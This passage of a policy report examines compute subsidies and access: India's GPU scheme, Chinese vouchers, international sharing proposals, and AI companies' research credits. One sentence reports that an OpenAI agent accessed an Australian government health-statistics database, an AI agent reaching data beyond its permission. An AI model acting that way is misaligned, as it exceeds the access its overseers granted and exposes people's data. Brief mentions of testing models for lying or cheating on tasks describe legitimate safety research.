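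Takshashila similarly estimates that model builders received over 85% of the subsidy. It calls the money "disbursed", but most of it must still have been only promised in February 2026. According to veda.ng, the IndiaAI Mission had by then received only ₹4 billion for all its activities, less than half of BharatGen's award alone.

It is also unclear how much of their compute bills the model builders pay themselves. Outlook Business reports that the government covers 100% of their compute costs, but its figures for Sarvam show a subsidy of ₹987 million on a cost of ₹2.47 billion, which is the usual 40%. In return, the government may take a 1–2% stake in Sarvam (Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*), much as Britain's Sovereign AI fund takes shares when it invests.

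The government has now chosen 20 proposals for national models, 12 for large models that handle several kinds of data and eight for small language models. ANI lists what the winners have released so far:

- Sarvam has launched language models with 30 billion and 105 billion weights.
- Gnani.AI has a speech-to-speech model.
- BharatGen has models that work in several Indian languages.
- Avataar AI has a model that generates video.

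The winners keep the intellectual property.

None of these can compete with the best American or Chinese models, and Takshashila says their main purpose is to help people use public services in their own languages. That seems a better use of the money than a late attempt to copy a frontier model, because commercial developers have less reason to serve speakers of smaller Indian languages.

Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India told Singh that the government should concentrate GPUs on a few strong groups, because scale matters so much for frontier models. He is right that dividing BharatGen's chips among 300 applicants would have produced no large model. The risk is that the government chooses the wrong groups, or that a strong group delivers something the government didn't ask for. Sarvam now plans to sell access to open-weight models, including Chinese ones. *India Wants AI Champions,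 Where is Its AI Industry?*, by the commentators Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, treats this as a symptom of a policy that supports selected companies without building an industry around them.

Private investors have been even more selective than the government, and subsidised compute hasn't been enough to attract much investment to most of the chosen startups. Sarvam raised $234 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, but most of the others have raised only a fraction of that, according to telecomlive's *AI mission startups face funding gap*.

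### Idle chips and startups that can't get any

In March 2026, telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* reported that users were running only a fifth of the scheme's GPUs. It attributed this to slow allocation, slow deployment and users' lack of money. According to veda.ng, The Economic Times gave more detail from a letter that IndiaAI sent to providers. The providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them to users, and the users were running 7,418. More than 60% of the committed GPUs therefore had no user, and about 40% of the assigned GPUs were idle.

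"There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior government official told Business Standard in October 2026. The official said the government had agreed to let providers sell their capacity to customers anywhere in the world, at commercial rates, until Indian demand grows.

Two weeks later, *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026), also in Business Standard, described the opposite problem. Founders and investors said companies were waiting three to four months for GPUs. Sheetal Lalwani, a co-founder of the payments company Juspay, said he wanted to spend more on them but couldn't get enough.

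Both accounts can be true. One of the founders runs a robotics company and was waiting for physical GPU cards, which a cloud scheme can't supply. Juspay is probably too large and too old to count as a startup under the rules. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that a large share of the scheme's chips suit inference better than training large models. A startup with free credits from a cloud company also has little reason to fill in government forms to get 40% off.

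In the ministry's latest bidding round, for 10,000 new GPUs, the government will guarantee the winning providers' income by buying five years of GPU time from them and handing it out as people apply. This should make providers keener to take part, but the government will pay for the chips even if nobody uses them. The government has also ordered its own AI system, rated at about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, for a data centre in Delhi. If the H100's rating of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second uses the same measure, the system is equivalent to about 1,100 H100s.

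Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half* that compute gets cheaper every year on its own, so India should spend more on collecting data in its own languages. This is a good argument for spending more on data, which gets only about 2% of the budget. It is less convincing as a case against buying compute, because a startup that needs to train a model this year can't wait for next year's prices. Sahdev also objects that the government is buying chips that will soon be obsolete. Providers bore that risk under the original scheme, but the government takes it on with five-year purchases.

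### Access for safety researchers

The IndiaAI Mission has a "Safe and Trusted AI" programme, which had started 13 projects by the end of 2025. Most are about bias, privacy and auditing. One, at IIT Jodhpur, is closer to safety research as defined here. It studies how to remove particular knowledge from a trained model (machine unlearning), which might one day help to remove dangerous knowledge. Going by veda.ng's figures, the programme gets about 0.2% of the mission's budget, or roughly ₹200 million over five years.

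India also has an AI Safety Institute, which works through partner institutions. It invited applications from them in May 2025. Researchers at partner universities can apply for compute on the same terms as everyone else. IndiaAI's published rules don't reserve any GPU-hours for them or the institute, and there seems to be no public record of how much compute they have used.

The standard terms are a poor fit for safety researchers, who have to pay 60% of the cost and have no product to sell. Subbarao told Singh that he would start by giving researchers in safety and Indian languages a basic allocation with very little paperwork. At the scheme's prices, a hundred free awards of 5,000 H100-hours each would cost only ₹76.5 million, well under 1% of BharatGen's award.

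### China's compute vouchers

Chinese cities and provinces give companies vouchers that pay part of their bills at approved data centres. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that at least 17 cities had promised such vouchers, typically worth between $140,000 and $280,000. Shanghai announced another ¥600 million (about $84 million) in vouchers in July 2025.

Shenzhen's scheme, which dates from late 2024, pays up to 50% of a contract to rent compute for training large models, or up to 60% for startups, with a limit of ¥10 million per recipient. Companies, universities and research institutes can all apply. To receive the full ¥10 million, a startup would have to sign a contract for almost ¥17 million and pay almost ¥7 million itself. The yearly budget of ¥500 million would cover only 50 awards of that size.

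Some local governments also use subsidies to promote Chinese chips. Chengdu designed its 2023 vouchers around local computing centres, one of which runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had offered cheaper electricity to data centres that use domestic chips, cutting their bills by up to half. These policies reduce China's exposure to American export controls. But most AI software is written for Nvidia's chips, so a research group with a voucher for an Ascend cluster may have to spend weeks adapting its code.

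Vouchers lower the price of compute for their holders but don't add to the supply, which mattered in 2024, when Chinese companies were struggling to buy advanced chips. By 2025, however, China had a lot of idle capacity. MIT Technology Review cited Chinese reports that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused, and Reuters reported that data centres were running at 20–30% of capacity. Local governments and inexperienced investors had built many of them in a hurry, often in remote places or with chips that few customers wanted.

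The central government hopes to match the spare capacity with users through a national computing network. The idea grew out of a 2022 plan called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", which set up eight hubs and encouraged companies in the crowded east to use data centres in the west, where land and power are cheaper. In 2025, Reuters reported that the industry ministry was working with state telecoms companies on a way to sell surplus compute from data centres across the country.

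A network like this should work well for jobs that fit inside one data centre, such as fine-tuning a small model. It can't easily combine scattered clusters for a large training run, because the links between them are too slow and many of them use incompatible hardware. China's idle chips are therefore much less useful for training a frontier model than one might expect from their total number.

### What changes when the state pays the bill

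A subsidy can push up the price of compute. Suppose a city has a fixed number of GPUs, all rented out at ¥10 an hour, and the government starts paying 40% of every bill. Users then pay ¥6, so demand rises and the owners can charge more. If they raise the price to ¥16.70, users pay about ¥10 again and the whole subsidy goes to the owners. Prices rise much less where chips are idle, because owners compete for customers, or where only a few users get the subsidy.

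India prevents this by fixing the price in advance. But providers that can charge commercial customers more then have little reason to keep their best chips for the scheme. Giving away compute on a public machine avoids both problems, though users have to queue.

Subsidies can give users more choice. Someone with a voucher can, in principle, pick the provider with the right chips and the best support, and leave if the service is bad, but the government decides which providers are on the list. Users of Isambard-AI cannot choose a provider, but they get access to a much larger cluster than a small Indian provider may be able to offer.

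A subsidy also gives the government less direct oversight than a public machine does. The operator of a public machine can see which jobs are running and stop them, and Britain reserves the right to pause anyone's access in an emergency. Under a subsidy, the private provider controls the machine, while the government sees an application and a bill. India's identity checks are fairly strong, since users log in through a government identity service and IndiaAI promises regular audits. But small requests are approved automatically, so nobody has to judge what the compute is for. The government can withdraw the subsidy from a user it is worried about, but the user may be able to carry on at full price.

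## Proposals to share compute between countries

Most of the programmes described so far serve a country's own researchers and companies. EuroHPC, which pools money from dozens of countries, is the main exception, but few of its members are poor. The United Nations, the Swiss government and several researchers have proposed ways to share compute more widely, but very little of what they propose is running yet.

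### Training chips, inference chips or neither

A common way to describe the global divide comes from Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. In October 2023 they went through the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. They listed every "cloud region", a group of linked data centres where customers can choose to run their work, and noted which of five Nvidia GPUs each region offered. There were 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, had GPUs. The team then sorted the world into three groups:

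- **Compute North:** The United States, China and 15 others offered the A100 or H100, the best chips for training at the time. India was the only one of the 15 in the Global South.
- **Compute South:** Thirteen countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, offered only the V100, a 2017 chip that is slow for training but adequate for inference.
- **Compute Desert:** All other countries had no cloud GPUs from these companies. This group includes some rich countries and most of the poorest ones.

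Ten experts the team interviewed helped explain the pattern. Developers can usually send training jobs to American data centres without losing much performance, so cloud companies have little reason to put their best chips elsewhere. Inference is more spread out because services like voice assistants respond faster when the server is close to the user.

The location of chips affects who can regulate AI. If a model runs on a country's territory, "then you can enforce compliance", Lehdonvirta told TIME. The owner's nationality also matters, because under the 2018 CLOUD Act American police can demand data from an American company even if its data centre is abroad.

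The census counted regions, not chips, so a region with fifty H100s counted the same as one with fifty thousand. It also left out private clusters, Google's own AI chips and public supercomputers. It therefore placed Finland in the Compute Desert, even though the country hosts LUMI, a EuroHPC machine with almost 12,000 GPUs.

Newer figures suggest that compute is more concentrated than the census implied. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel, which reported in July 2026 that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. That leaves about 10% for all other countries, which had just over half of the GPU-equipped cloud regions in 2023. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) takes the same shares from the 2025 dataset by Pilz and colleagues,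 so the panel's figures are probably more than a year old and cover only a fraction of the world's chips.

India's subsidy scheme and Europe's JUPITER have grown since then, but together they come to well under 1% of Stanford HAI's world total.

The compute divide matters more for building AI than for using it. Gomes cites Stanford figures showing that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, and small open-weight models now run on ordinary computers. A country without advanced chips can adapt one of these models to its own needs, but it can't train a large one from scratch.

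### What is running and what isn't

| Scheme | Sponsor | What it would share | Money | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | UN Secretary-General | Grants for basic compute, data, skills and models | $1 billion to $3 billion sought | Proposed |
| Network of AI capacity-building centres | UN-promoted | Cooperation between AI institutions | Unclear | Set up in July 2026 |
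| International Computation and AI Network | Swiss government and research institutes | Supercomputer time and expertise | Unclear | Running |
| Development-bank finance for compute | UN, and a study funded by the Asian Development Bank | Grants and loans for public-interest compute | No amount set | Recommended |
| Allied frontier partnership | An academic proposal | Joint training of frontier models | Possibly hundreds of billions of dollars | Proposed |

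### The UN's plan for a global fund

The UN's most detailed plan is *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, a July 2025 report by Secretary-General António Guterres. It divides countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable internet and electricity, very little compute and few AI specialists. Tier 1 countries typically have basic compute in universities or government institutions, and tier 4 countries train large models of their own. The proposed fund would aim to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years by helping each one reach a minimum level of compute, data, skills and access to models.

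Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money. The report also suggests that large technology platforms could donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Independent technical panels would assess projects, and a steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients' representatives would guide the fund's decisions. A separate matching service would connect countries with companies willing to provide free or discounted compute credits or training.

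The fund wouldn't buy much compute. The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable, so an equal split of $3 billion would give each about $33 million. If a quarter of that went on chips, each country could buy about 200 H100s at the price NSF paid to expand Expanse, slightly fewer than Stanford has in Marlowe. A $1 billion fund would buy each country about 70. If the fund started with a small group of countries, each would get more, but none would come close to training a frontier model. Two hundred H100s would still be very useful to a national university that now has none.

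Guterres later said he would soon begin consultations on setting up the fund, according to the United Nations. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that the target was $3 billion, "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company" (UN Geneva, 2026). There seems to be no public record of anyone paying into it since. The fund will also lose its main advocate when Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

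The UN has made more progress with meetings and networks. The Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building started in Geneva on 5 July 2026, with institutions from Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). The network could help train people, but its members don't appear to have promised any particular amount of compute.

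The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened the next day. The co-chairs' summary mentions calls for more investment in computing power, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The next session is in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues report that the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

### The Swiss network

The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) is the closest to a working global programme. Swissinfo reports that it matches scientific projects in developing countries with supercomputers and experts elsewhere. According to Switzerland Global Enterprise, its founders include the Swiss foreign ministry, the federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne, the Swiss and Finnish supercomputing centres, and Data Science Africa.

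ICAIN mostly helps people use machines that others have already paid for. This makes it cheap and quick to expand, but the owners can take back the computing time when their own researchers need it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes ICAIN as a "CERN for AI", which is too generous. CERN's member states pay for a shared laboratory under a treaty, and EuroHPC is closer to that model.

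According to Innovation Park Zurich's *International Computational and AI Network Meeting* (2024), ICAIN was launching pilot projects in October 2024 and planned to be fully running by early 2025. In New Delhi in February 2026, it presented Apertus, an open multilingual model from the two Swiss institutes (Swiss FDFA, *Swiss session at the AI Impact Summit*, 2026). ITU mentions a partnership with AI Singapore to use the Swiss model in Southeast Asia.

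ICAIN doesn't seem to publish how many GPU-hours it has provided or how many projects have received them. Switzerland could easily fix this. Even a small share of Alps, the country's largest supercomputer, would greatly help researchers in countries with no advanced GPUs.

### Development banks

Development banks such as the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank lend money to poorer countries, often on easy terms. The UN wants them to finance projects jointly with the Global Fund, which would provide grants while the banks provided loans. The poorest countries would rely mainly on grants at first, because their AI projects are unlikely to earn enough to repay a loan.

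The Asian Development Bank has funded research on a related idea. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) study what AI systems would need to count as "digital public goods", meaning open software, data or other resources that meet agreed standards and support development. They recommend a strategy for access to public-interest compute, covering AI development, fine-tuning and inference. An open-weight model is of little use to a health ministry that has no hardware to run it. The strategy is still only a recommendation, and the bank's funding did not cover GPUs.

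Loans suit power lines and data-centre buildings, which last for decades, better than GPUs, which can be out of date in five years. A country that bought GPUs with a twenty-year loan would still be paying for them long after that. The same problem affects the UN's proposal for "AI development bonds", which would raise money now against donors' pledges for future years. Banks could lend for the long-lived parts of a compute programme, and grants could cover the chips or cloud time.

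### An allied project at the frontier

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies pool compute to train frontier models together at a few highly secure sites. They would start with a pilot, increase their investment if it worked, and eventually bring the remaining frontier projects into the partnership. After that, they would seek agreements with adversaries.

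Allies might want to pool resources because very few countries could pay on their own for a leading training run in 2030. Belfield estimates that such a run could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and tens of millions of H100-equivalents. That is more chips than Stanford HAI counts in the world today.

Belfield argues that a joint project would be safer, more legitimate and harder to misuse than rival projects run by companies or single governments. Allied governments would get a say in how the most capable models are built, which most of them now lack. But the plan wouldn't give startups or universities any compute, and it would put the most capable AI in even fewer hands. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well the governments control the project and each other.

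No government has adopted this plan. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) also calls for democracies to work together on AI infrastructure, and argues that they have only "a narrow window to pull ahead". The nearest existing initiative is Pax Silica, which the US government launched in December 2025 and now has 24 signatories. It tries to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs to AI, but doesn't pool compute. Its first call for funding is for a system to speed up shipments and track where goods come from, starting with a pilot in Panama.

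### Why a leading country might share

The simplest argument for sharing compute is fairness. AI is likely to affect every country, including those with no say in how companies build it. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan, speaking at the UN in September 2026, supported slowing down frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". South Korea proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country misses out on the basic benefits. In the consultations before the Global Dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first, whereas most other groups ranked safety first. It will be hard to persuade many governments to accept a safety agreement that offers nothing on access.

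Sharing compute could also produce more experts who don't depend on the leading developers. That same month, Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Countries that don't build frontier models will still face incidents like this and need people who can investigate them. Training these people takes tens of thousands of GPU-hours and access to closed models, but it doesn't require a national frontier programme.

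The most ambitious argument is for a bargain in which countries get compute in return for safety commitments. Belfield's version takes its structure from nuclear treaties:

1. Each country regulates its own frontier developers, with rules on risk assessment, security and testing.
2. An international agency checks that the rules meet a common standard and that the country enforces them.
3. Only countries that pass can import the most advanced chips.
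4. A registry tracks the chips, and inspectors carry out random audits.

The scheme could work because few companies make advanced chips. Belfield points out that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while goods on the nuclear control lists have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He acknowledges that the scheme would weaken if developers learned to train frontier models with much less compute or across many scattered sites.

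The harder problem is finding countries for which the bargain makes sense. A tier 0 country's promise not to train dangerous frontier models would achieve little, because it couldn't train one anyway. China's promise would matter far more, but China is the country American officials have tried hardest to keep advanced chips from. The bargain looks most useful for countries in between, which want large data centres and could host risky training runs.

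Under a milder version, countries would negotiate access and safety together without making one a condition of the other. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes two frameworks, one for testing frontier models and one for access to AI infrastructure. This would be easier to agree on, but a country could accept the compute and ignore the testing framework.

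### Why it might refuse

A leading country might lose some of its advantage by sharing compute. This is a serious objection to an allied frontier project, where partners could learn how to build the most capable models, but a weak one to the Global Fund, because a few hundred H100s per country wouldn't threaten anyone's lead.

Recipients could also pass chips on. Gomes reports that in 2025 the US Justice Department broke up a network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At Expanse's price, that would buy about 4,000 GPUs, not far short of the number in Isambard-AI. A donor can avoid most of this risk by keeping the chips at home and letting foreign researchers log in.

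Using another country's compute makes the recipient more dependent on that country. A researcher in Kenya who relies on a Swiss or American machine can lose access because of a budget cut or a diplomatic dispute. Even paying customers face this risk. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Small local clusters and open-weight models that countries can run themselves would give them a fallback.

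Refusing to share has risks too. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards smuggled chips, unmonitored local models and providers outside Western rules. This is probably true of users who just want compute, but someone planning serious misuse would avoid a supervised service anyway. China is also offering an alternative. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to create its World AI Cooperation Organization, and the action plan China released alongside it covers computing.

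### Export controls and American policy

American export controls also limit what other donors can share, because nearly all the best chips are American designs and the rules can still apply when a foreign owner sends the chips to a third country. The effect is visible in the 2023 census, which found that none of the Chinese cloud regions offered the H100 or the slower versions that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. The six companies had no GPU regions in Russia or Iran.

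The US government has changed these export rules repeatedly. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule, discussed at the time in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, that sorted importing countries into three tiers. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Frequent changes make it hard to plan a shared machine that will take years to build, which is another reason to start with remote access to existing machines.

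At the end of 2026, American policy favours selling AI to partners over contributing to a common pool. In June the United States and 34 other countries signed a pro-growth statement on AI opportunity. At the Global Dialogue in July, the American delegate emphasised adoption and economic growth. In September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An international agency with the power to decide who can import American chips would be a form of global governance, so Belfield's bargain has little chance under this administration. Switzerland and other countries could expand programmes like ICAIN now, because these don't need American approval for a new institution.

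## Credits and free access from AI and cloud companies

AI developers give outsiders API credits and free subscriptions to their finished models, while cloud companies give credits or free time on their chips. Some of this help reaches American researchers through NAIRR, but the companies run most of the schemes themselves. They decide who gets access and what those people may do with it.

### What the main schemes offer

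| Scheme | Who can apply | What they get | How long it lasts | Testing for harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Academics, research organisations and nonprofits | Up to $1,000 of API credits | 12 months | Yes, within the usual rules for users |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Researchers in AI safety and alignment | $1,000 of API credits, rarely more | Not stated | Yes, within the usual rules |
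| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | University researchers in science, maths or engineering | Three ChatGPT Plus seats | Up to 12 months | Not the purpose; usual rules apply |
| Claude Team plan for scientists | Heads of university and nonprofit labs | 1 to 25 seats, free or $15 a month each | 12 months | Not the purpose; usual rules apply |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Any researcher with a scientific project | Up to $50,000 of credits | Not stated | Not the purpose; usual rules apply |
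| Google TPU Research Cloud | Researchers who will share their results | Free time on Google's AI chips | Varies | Yes, on models that users run themselves |
| Cloud credits for startups | Young companies | Up to hundreds of thousands of dollars | Usually one or two years | Yes, on models that users run themselves |

Only the first two schemes are aimed at safety research. OpenAI's topics include alignment, robustness, misuse and interpretability, although API credits are a poor tool for interpretability. It particularly wants applications from early-stage researchers with little money. OpenAI reviews applications once a quarter. According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, credits arrive four to six weeks after a review finishes, so someone who just misses a review could wait more than four months for $1,000.

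Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month. It sometimes receives thousands in a week and doesn't reply to the people it turns down, according to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*.

The free subscriptions are newer and much larger in scale. OpenAI launched its scheme in July 2026, planning to reach 100,000 researchers through 2027. At launch, each approved researcher could invite up to four collaborators (OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*). By late November, new awards came with only three seats in total, although collaborators could now work at a different university (OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*). Earlier awards keep their original terms. Applicants must have published in the past three years in one of seven fields. These include computer science, so many safety researchers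 qualify, but a philosopher or political scientist who studies AI doesn't.

Anthropic followed in August with 10,000 seats. *Claude Team for Scientists*, a University of Maryland guide for its engineering school, estimates that a ten-person group would save roughly $2,400 a year. At that rate, all 10,000 seats are worth about $2.4 million a year.

Each free seat also adds $20 a month in API credits to a shared balance, up to $500 a month for the whole group (Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*). A lab with 25 free seats therefore gets $6,000 of API credits over a year, six times the standard award in Anthropic's programme for safety researchers. A computer science lab that works on safety can apply for the seats and may find them the better offer, but independent researchers with no university or institute can't apply.

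Google and the other cloud companies give compute instead of access to a finished model. Google's TPU Research Cloud lends researchers TPUs, its own AI chips. These suit people who want to train small models or study open-weight ones. In 2025 Google also offered AI startups up to $350,000 in cloud credits over two years, and Amazon and Microsoft had similar schemes. OpenAI no longer offers credits to startups.

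### What $1,000 buys

The value of a $1,000 grant depends on the experiment. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens, averaged over prompts and replies. A short question and answer of 1,000 tokens would cost one cent, so the grant would pay for 100,000 of them, which is plenty for measuring how often a model flatters its users.

Testing AI agents is far more expensive, because an agent may read and write millions of tokens during one task. A run that used two million tokens would cost $20, so the grant would cover 50 runs. If the agent does something harmful in 1% of runs, the team would have only about a 40% chance of seeing it at least once.

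The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026. At that rate, a $1,000 grant would last ten hours and Anthropic's largest science grant would last three weeks. An outsider who spread $1,000 evenly over a year would have $2.74 a day, and the OpenAI median is nearly 900 times that. The gap may already be wider. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found that recent rate of growth among the company's researchers.

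The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and a subscription usually allows more use than the same money would buy through the API. Most outsiders who test a model's behaviour also don't need $2,400 of AI a day. But researchers who want agents to write their code and run their experiments may well need that much, and working this way is becoming normal in AI research. The compute divide, which used to be mainly about who could train large models, is now also about who can afford to use them heavily.

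### Awarded but not authorised

People who win free access aren't always allowed to use it. *After the Award*, by Olga Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University in New York, is the main study of this authorization gap. She collected the public documents of 15 schemes on 19 September 2026 and kept the ten that were still open and offered researchers AI models or AI-capable compute. Six belonged to OpenAI or Anthropic, three to universities or a university consortium, and the tenth was NAIRR. She dropped two general cloud-credit schemes, from Google and Amazon, because their pages didn't mention AI, and three others because their deadlines had passed.

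Lavinda then had two separate AI-assisted passes answer the same set of questions about each scheme, without either seeing the other's answers.

| What the documents showed | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stated who could apply | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Excluded some types of institution | 5 | 5 |
| Didn't say how long access lasts | 6 | 6 |
| Reported no measure of use or results | 7 | 7 |
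| Didn't say who is responsible for how people use the access | 5 | 7 |
| Didn't show a clear path from award to use without the institution's help | 8 | 9 |

She had expected the schemes to contain many hidden requirements, such as a signature that only a university office could provide, but both passes found just three across all ten schemes. She reports that the evidence didn't support her hypothesis. The schemes were vague about what happened after entry, though they made it clear how to get in.

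The second part of the study follows a university researcher who had won a workspace with 25 seats, apparently under Anthropic's plan, and wanted to use it with supervised students on public data. The university's policy told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. The researcher did so and received an automated ticket. Eighteen days later, the university hadn't approved or refused the request, asked for documents or said who would decide. It still hadn't replied when the study came out.

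That researcher was Lavinda herself, which is the study's most obvious weakness. She acknowledges that one case can show how a delay happens but not how common delays are. The 18 days also ran from about 9 to 27 September, when American universities are busy with a new academic year, and a university could reasonably need longer to review a contract.

The survey of schemes has problems too. Lavinda measured agreement between the two AI-assisted passes with Cohen's kappa, a score on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The passes agreed perfectly on duration, but scored only 0.28 on whether there was a clear path to use. For most of the eight or nine schemes without a clear path, the documents were "unclear" or a problem was "possible". Only one pass found a definite problem, in one scheme. Both passes could also make the same mistake because they were AI-assisted,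 so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people.

A detail the survey lists as missing may be on another page. Both passes of the survey recorded no duration for NAIRR, although it gives projects twelve months. OpenAI's free seats were also among the six schemes with no stated duration in September, but OpenAI's page now gives one. The survey is better evidence that the documents are hard to follow than that researchers can't use their awards.

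Still, the delay she describes could cause a researcher who follows every rule to lose the award. Anthropic's twelve months start when the researcher signs up, or at the launch date if that was later, and not when the university approves. *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026), the legal terms of the offer, also allows Anthropic to withdraw the discount after 90 days without use. Anthropic could fix this by counting from first use.

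Lavinda suggests that schemes report how many awards are used, how long recipients take to start using them, and whether the work is still active after a set time, such as 90 days. Companies could collect these figures easily, because they can already see when an account is active. Universities could help by publishing who makes the decision and how long it should take. The University of Maryland does part of this in its guide, where it asks engineering labs to email the IT team before they apply and warns that a lab's new workspace will be separate from the school's existing one.

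### Startups and the cloud

A startup with cloud credits builds its product on the donor's machines, and often on the donor's databases and other services. When the credits run out, the startup has to pay the normal price or move its product elsewhere.

Switching cloud providers can cost more than it saves. Suppose a startup's cloud bill is $20,000 a month and a rival would charge 30% less, saving it $6,000 a month. If two engineers who cost $15,000 a month each need three months to make the move, the startup spends $90,000 and needs 15 months of savings to recover it, which is further ahead than many startups can plan.

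The best evidence on this kind of dependence is about much larger deals. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. They used the agency's legal powers to get internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

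The cloud companies had invested about $24 billion in the two developers, who had agreed to spend much of it on their investors' clouds. FTC staff call this "circular spending". Google, for example, had reportedly invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which committed to spending at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. One cloud company noted internally that such a deal carried little risk because, if its partner ran out of money, it could sell the computing capacity to someone else or use it itself. Giving credits to a startup is a similar arrangement on a smaller scale.

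The FTC staff identified two obstacles to switching cloud companies. Contracts can include spending commitments or require a developer to use only one cloud, and software written for one company's systems takes work to move. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Switching is harder when software is written for chips that only one cloud rents out, as was then true of Google's and Amazon's own chips. A research group that writes its code for free Google TPUs has the same problem on a smaller scale, though it can reduce the risk by using software that also runs on Nvidia's chips.

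Large partnerships can also affect startups that aren't part of them, since credits are of little use if the provider has no chips to rent. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve "a growing number of startups" that needed GPUs for short periods and couldn't sign long contracts. Another internal document contains a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs.

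These findings don't show that ordinary startup credits cause harm. The FTC staff studied three unusually large partnerships, using company documents from no later than September 2024, and didn't assess whether anyone had broken the law. OpenAI has since bought compute from several other cloud companies, so even an exclusive deal can end, but a ten-person startup lacks OpenAI's bargaining power. Free compute worth $350,000 may still be a very good deal for such a startup if it keeps its data and software easy to move.

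### Depending on the company you study

Depending on a company for access is more awkward for safety researchers, because they may need to publish bad news about that company. A $50,000 grant or a close relationship with the company's staff might lead some researchers to soften their conclusions, though a $1,000 grant is probably too small to influence many. An independent funder could remove this pressure by buying the credits instead.

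Paying for access would not solve the bigger problem that the company can suspend an account, change its rules or retire a model halfway through a study. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), which covered safety researchers testing models before release, allowed OpenAI to review their prompts and the model's replies, and to change, interrupt or cancel their access. Governments can also intervene, as the US did with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

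Anthropic can end its free-seat offer for scientists at any time, but labs that already have seats keep their price for the rest of the twelve months unless they become ineligible or stop using the seats.

The rules on harmful requests matter most for research on misuse. A researcher can usually test whether a model lies to its users or cheats on programming tasks without asking for anything forbidden, but testing whether it will help someone write malware or make a weapon means asking for what the rules prohibit. Anthropic takes action when an organisation's rate of violations passes a threshold, and a serious tester may pass it faster than a criminal who sends only a few careful prompts.

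Anthropic offers two alternatives. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an internal exemption, and people who study jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) can apply to a programme that pays for reports of them. Both are useful, but an exemption that depends on a close working relationship with an employee is hard for new or critical researchers to get.

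OpenAI tells researchers to appeal if they think it has suspended them by mistake. An appeal may restore the account, but the research has to stop in the meantime. OpenAI doesn't extend credits beyond twelve months, so a long suspension could also leave researchers with much less time to use them. Researchers can't take their credits with them when they change universities.

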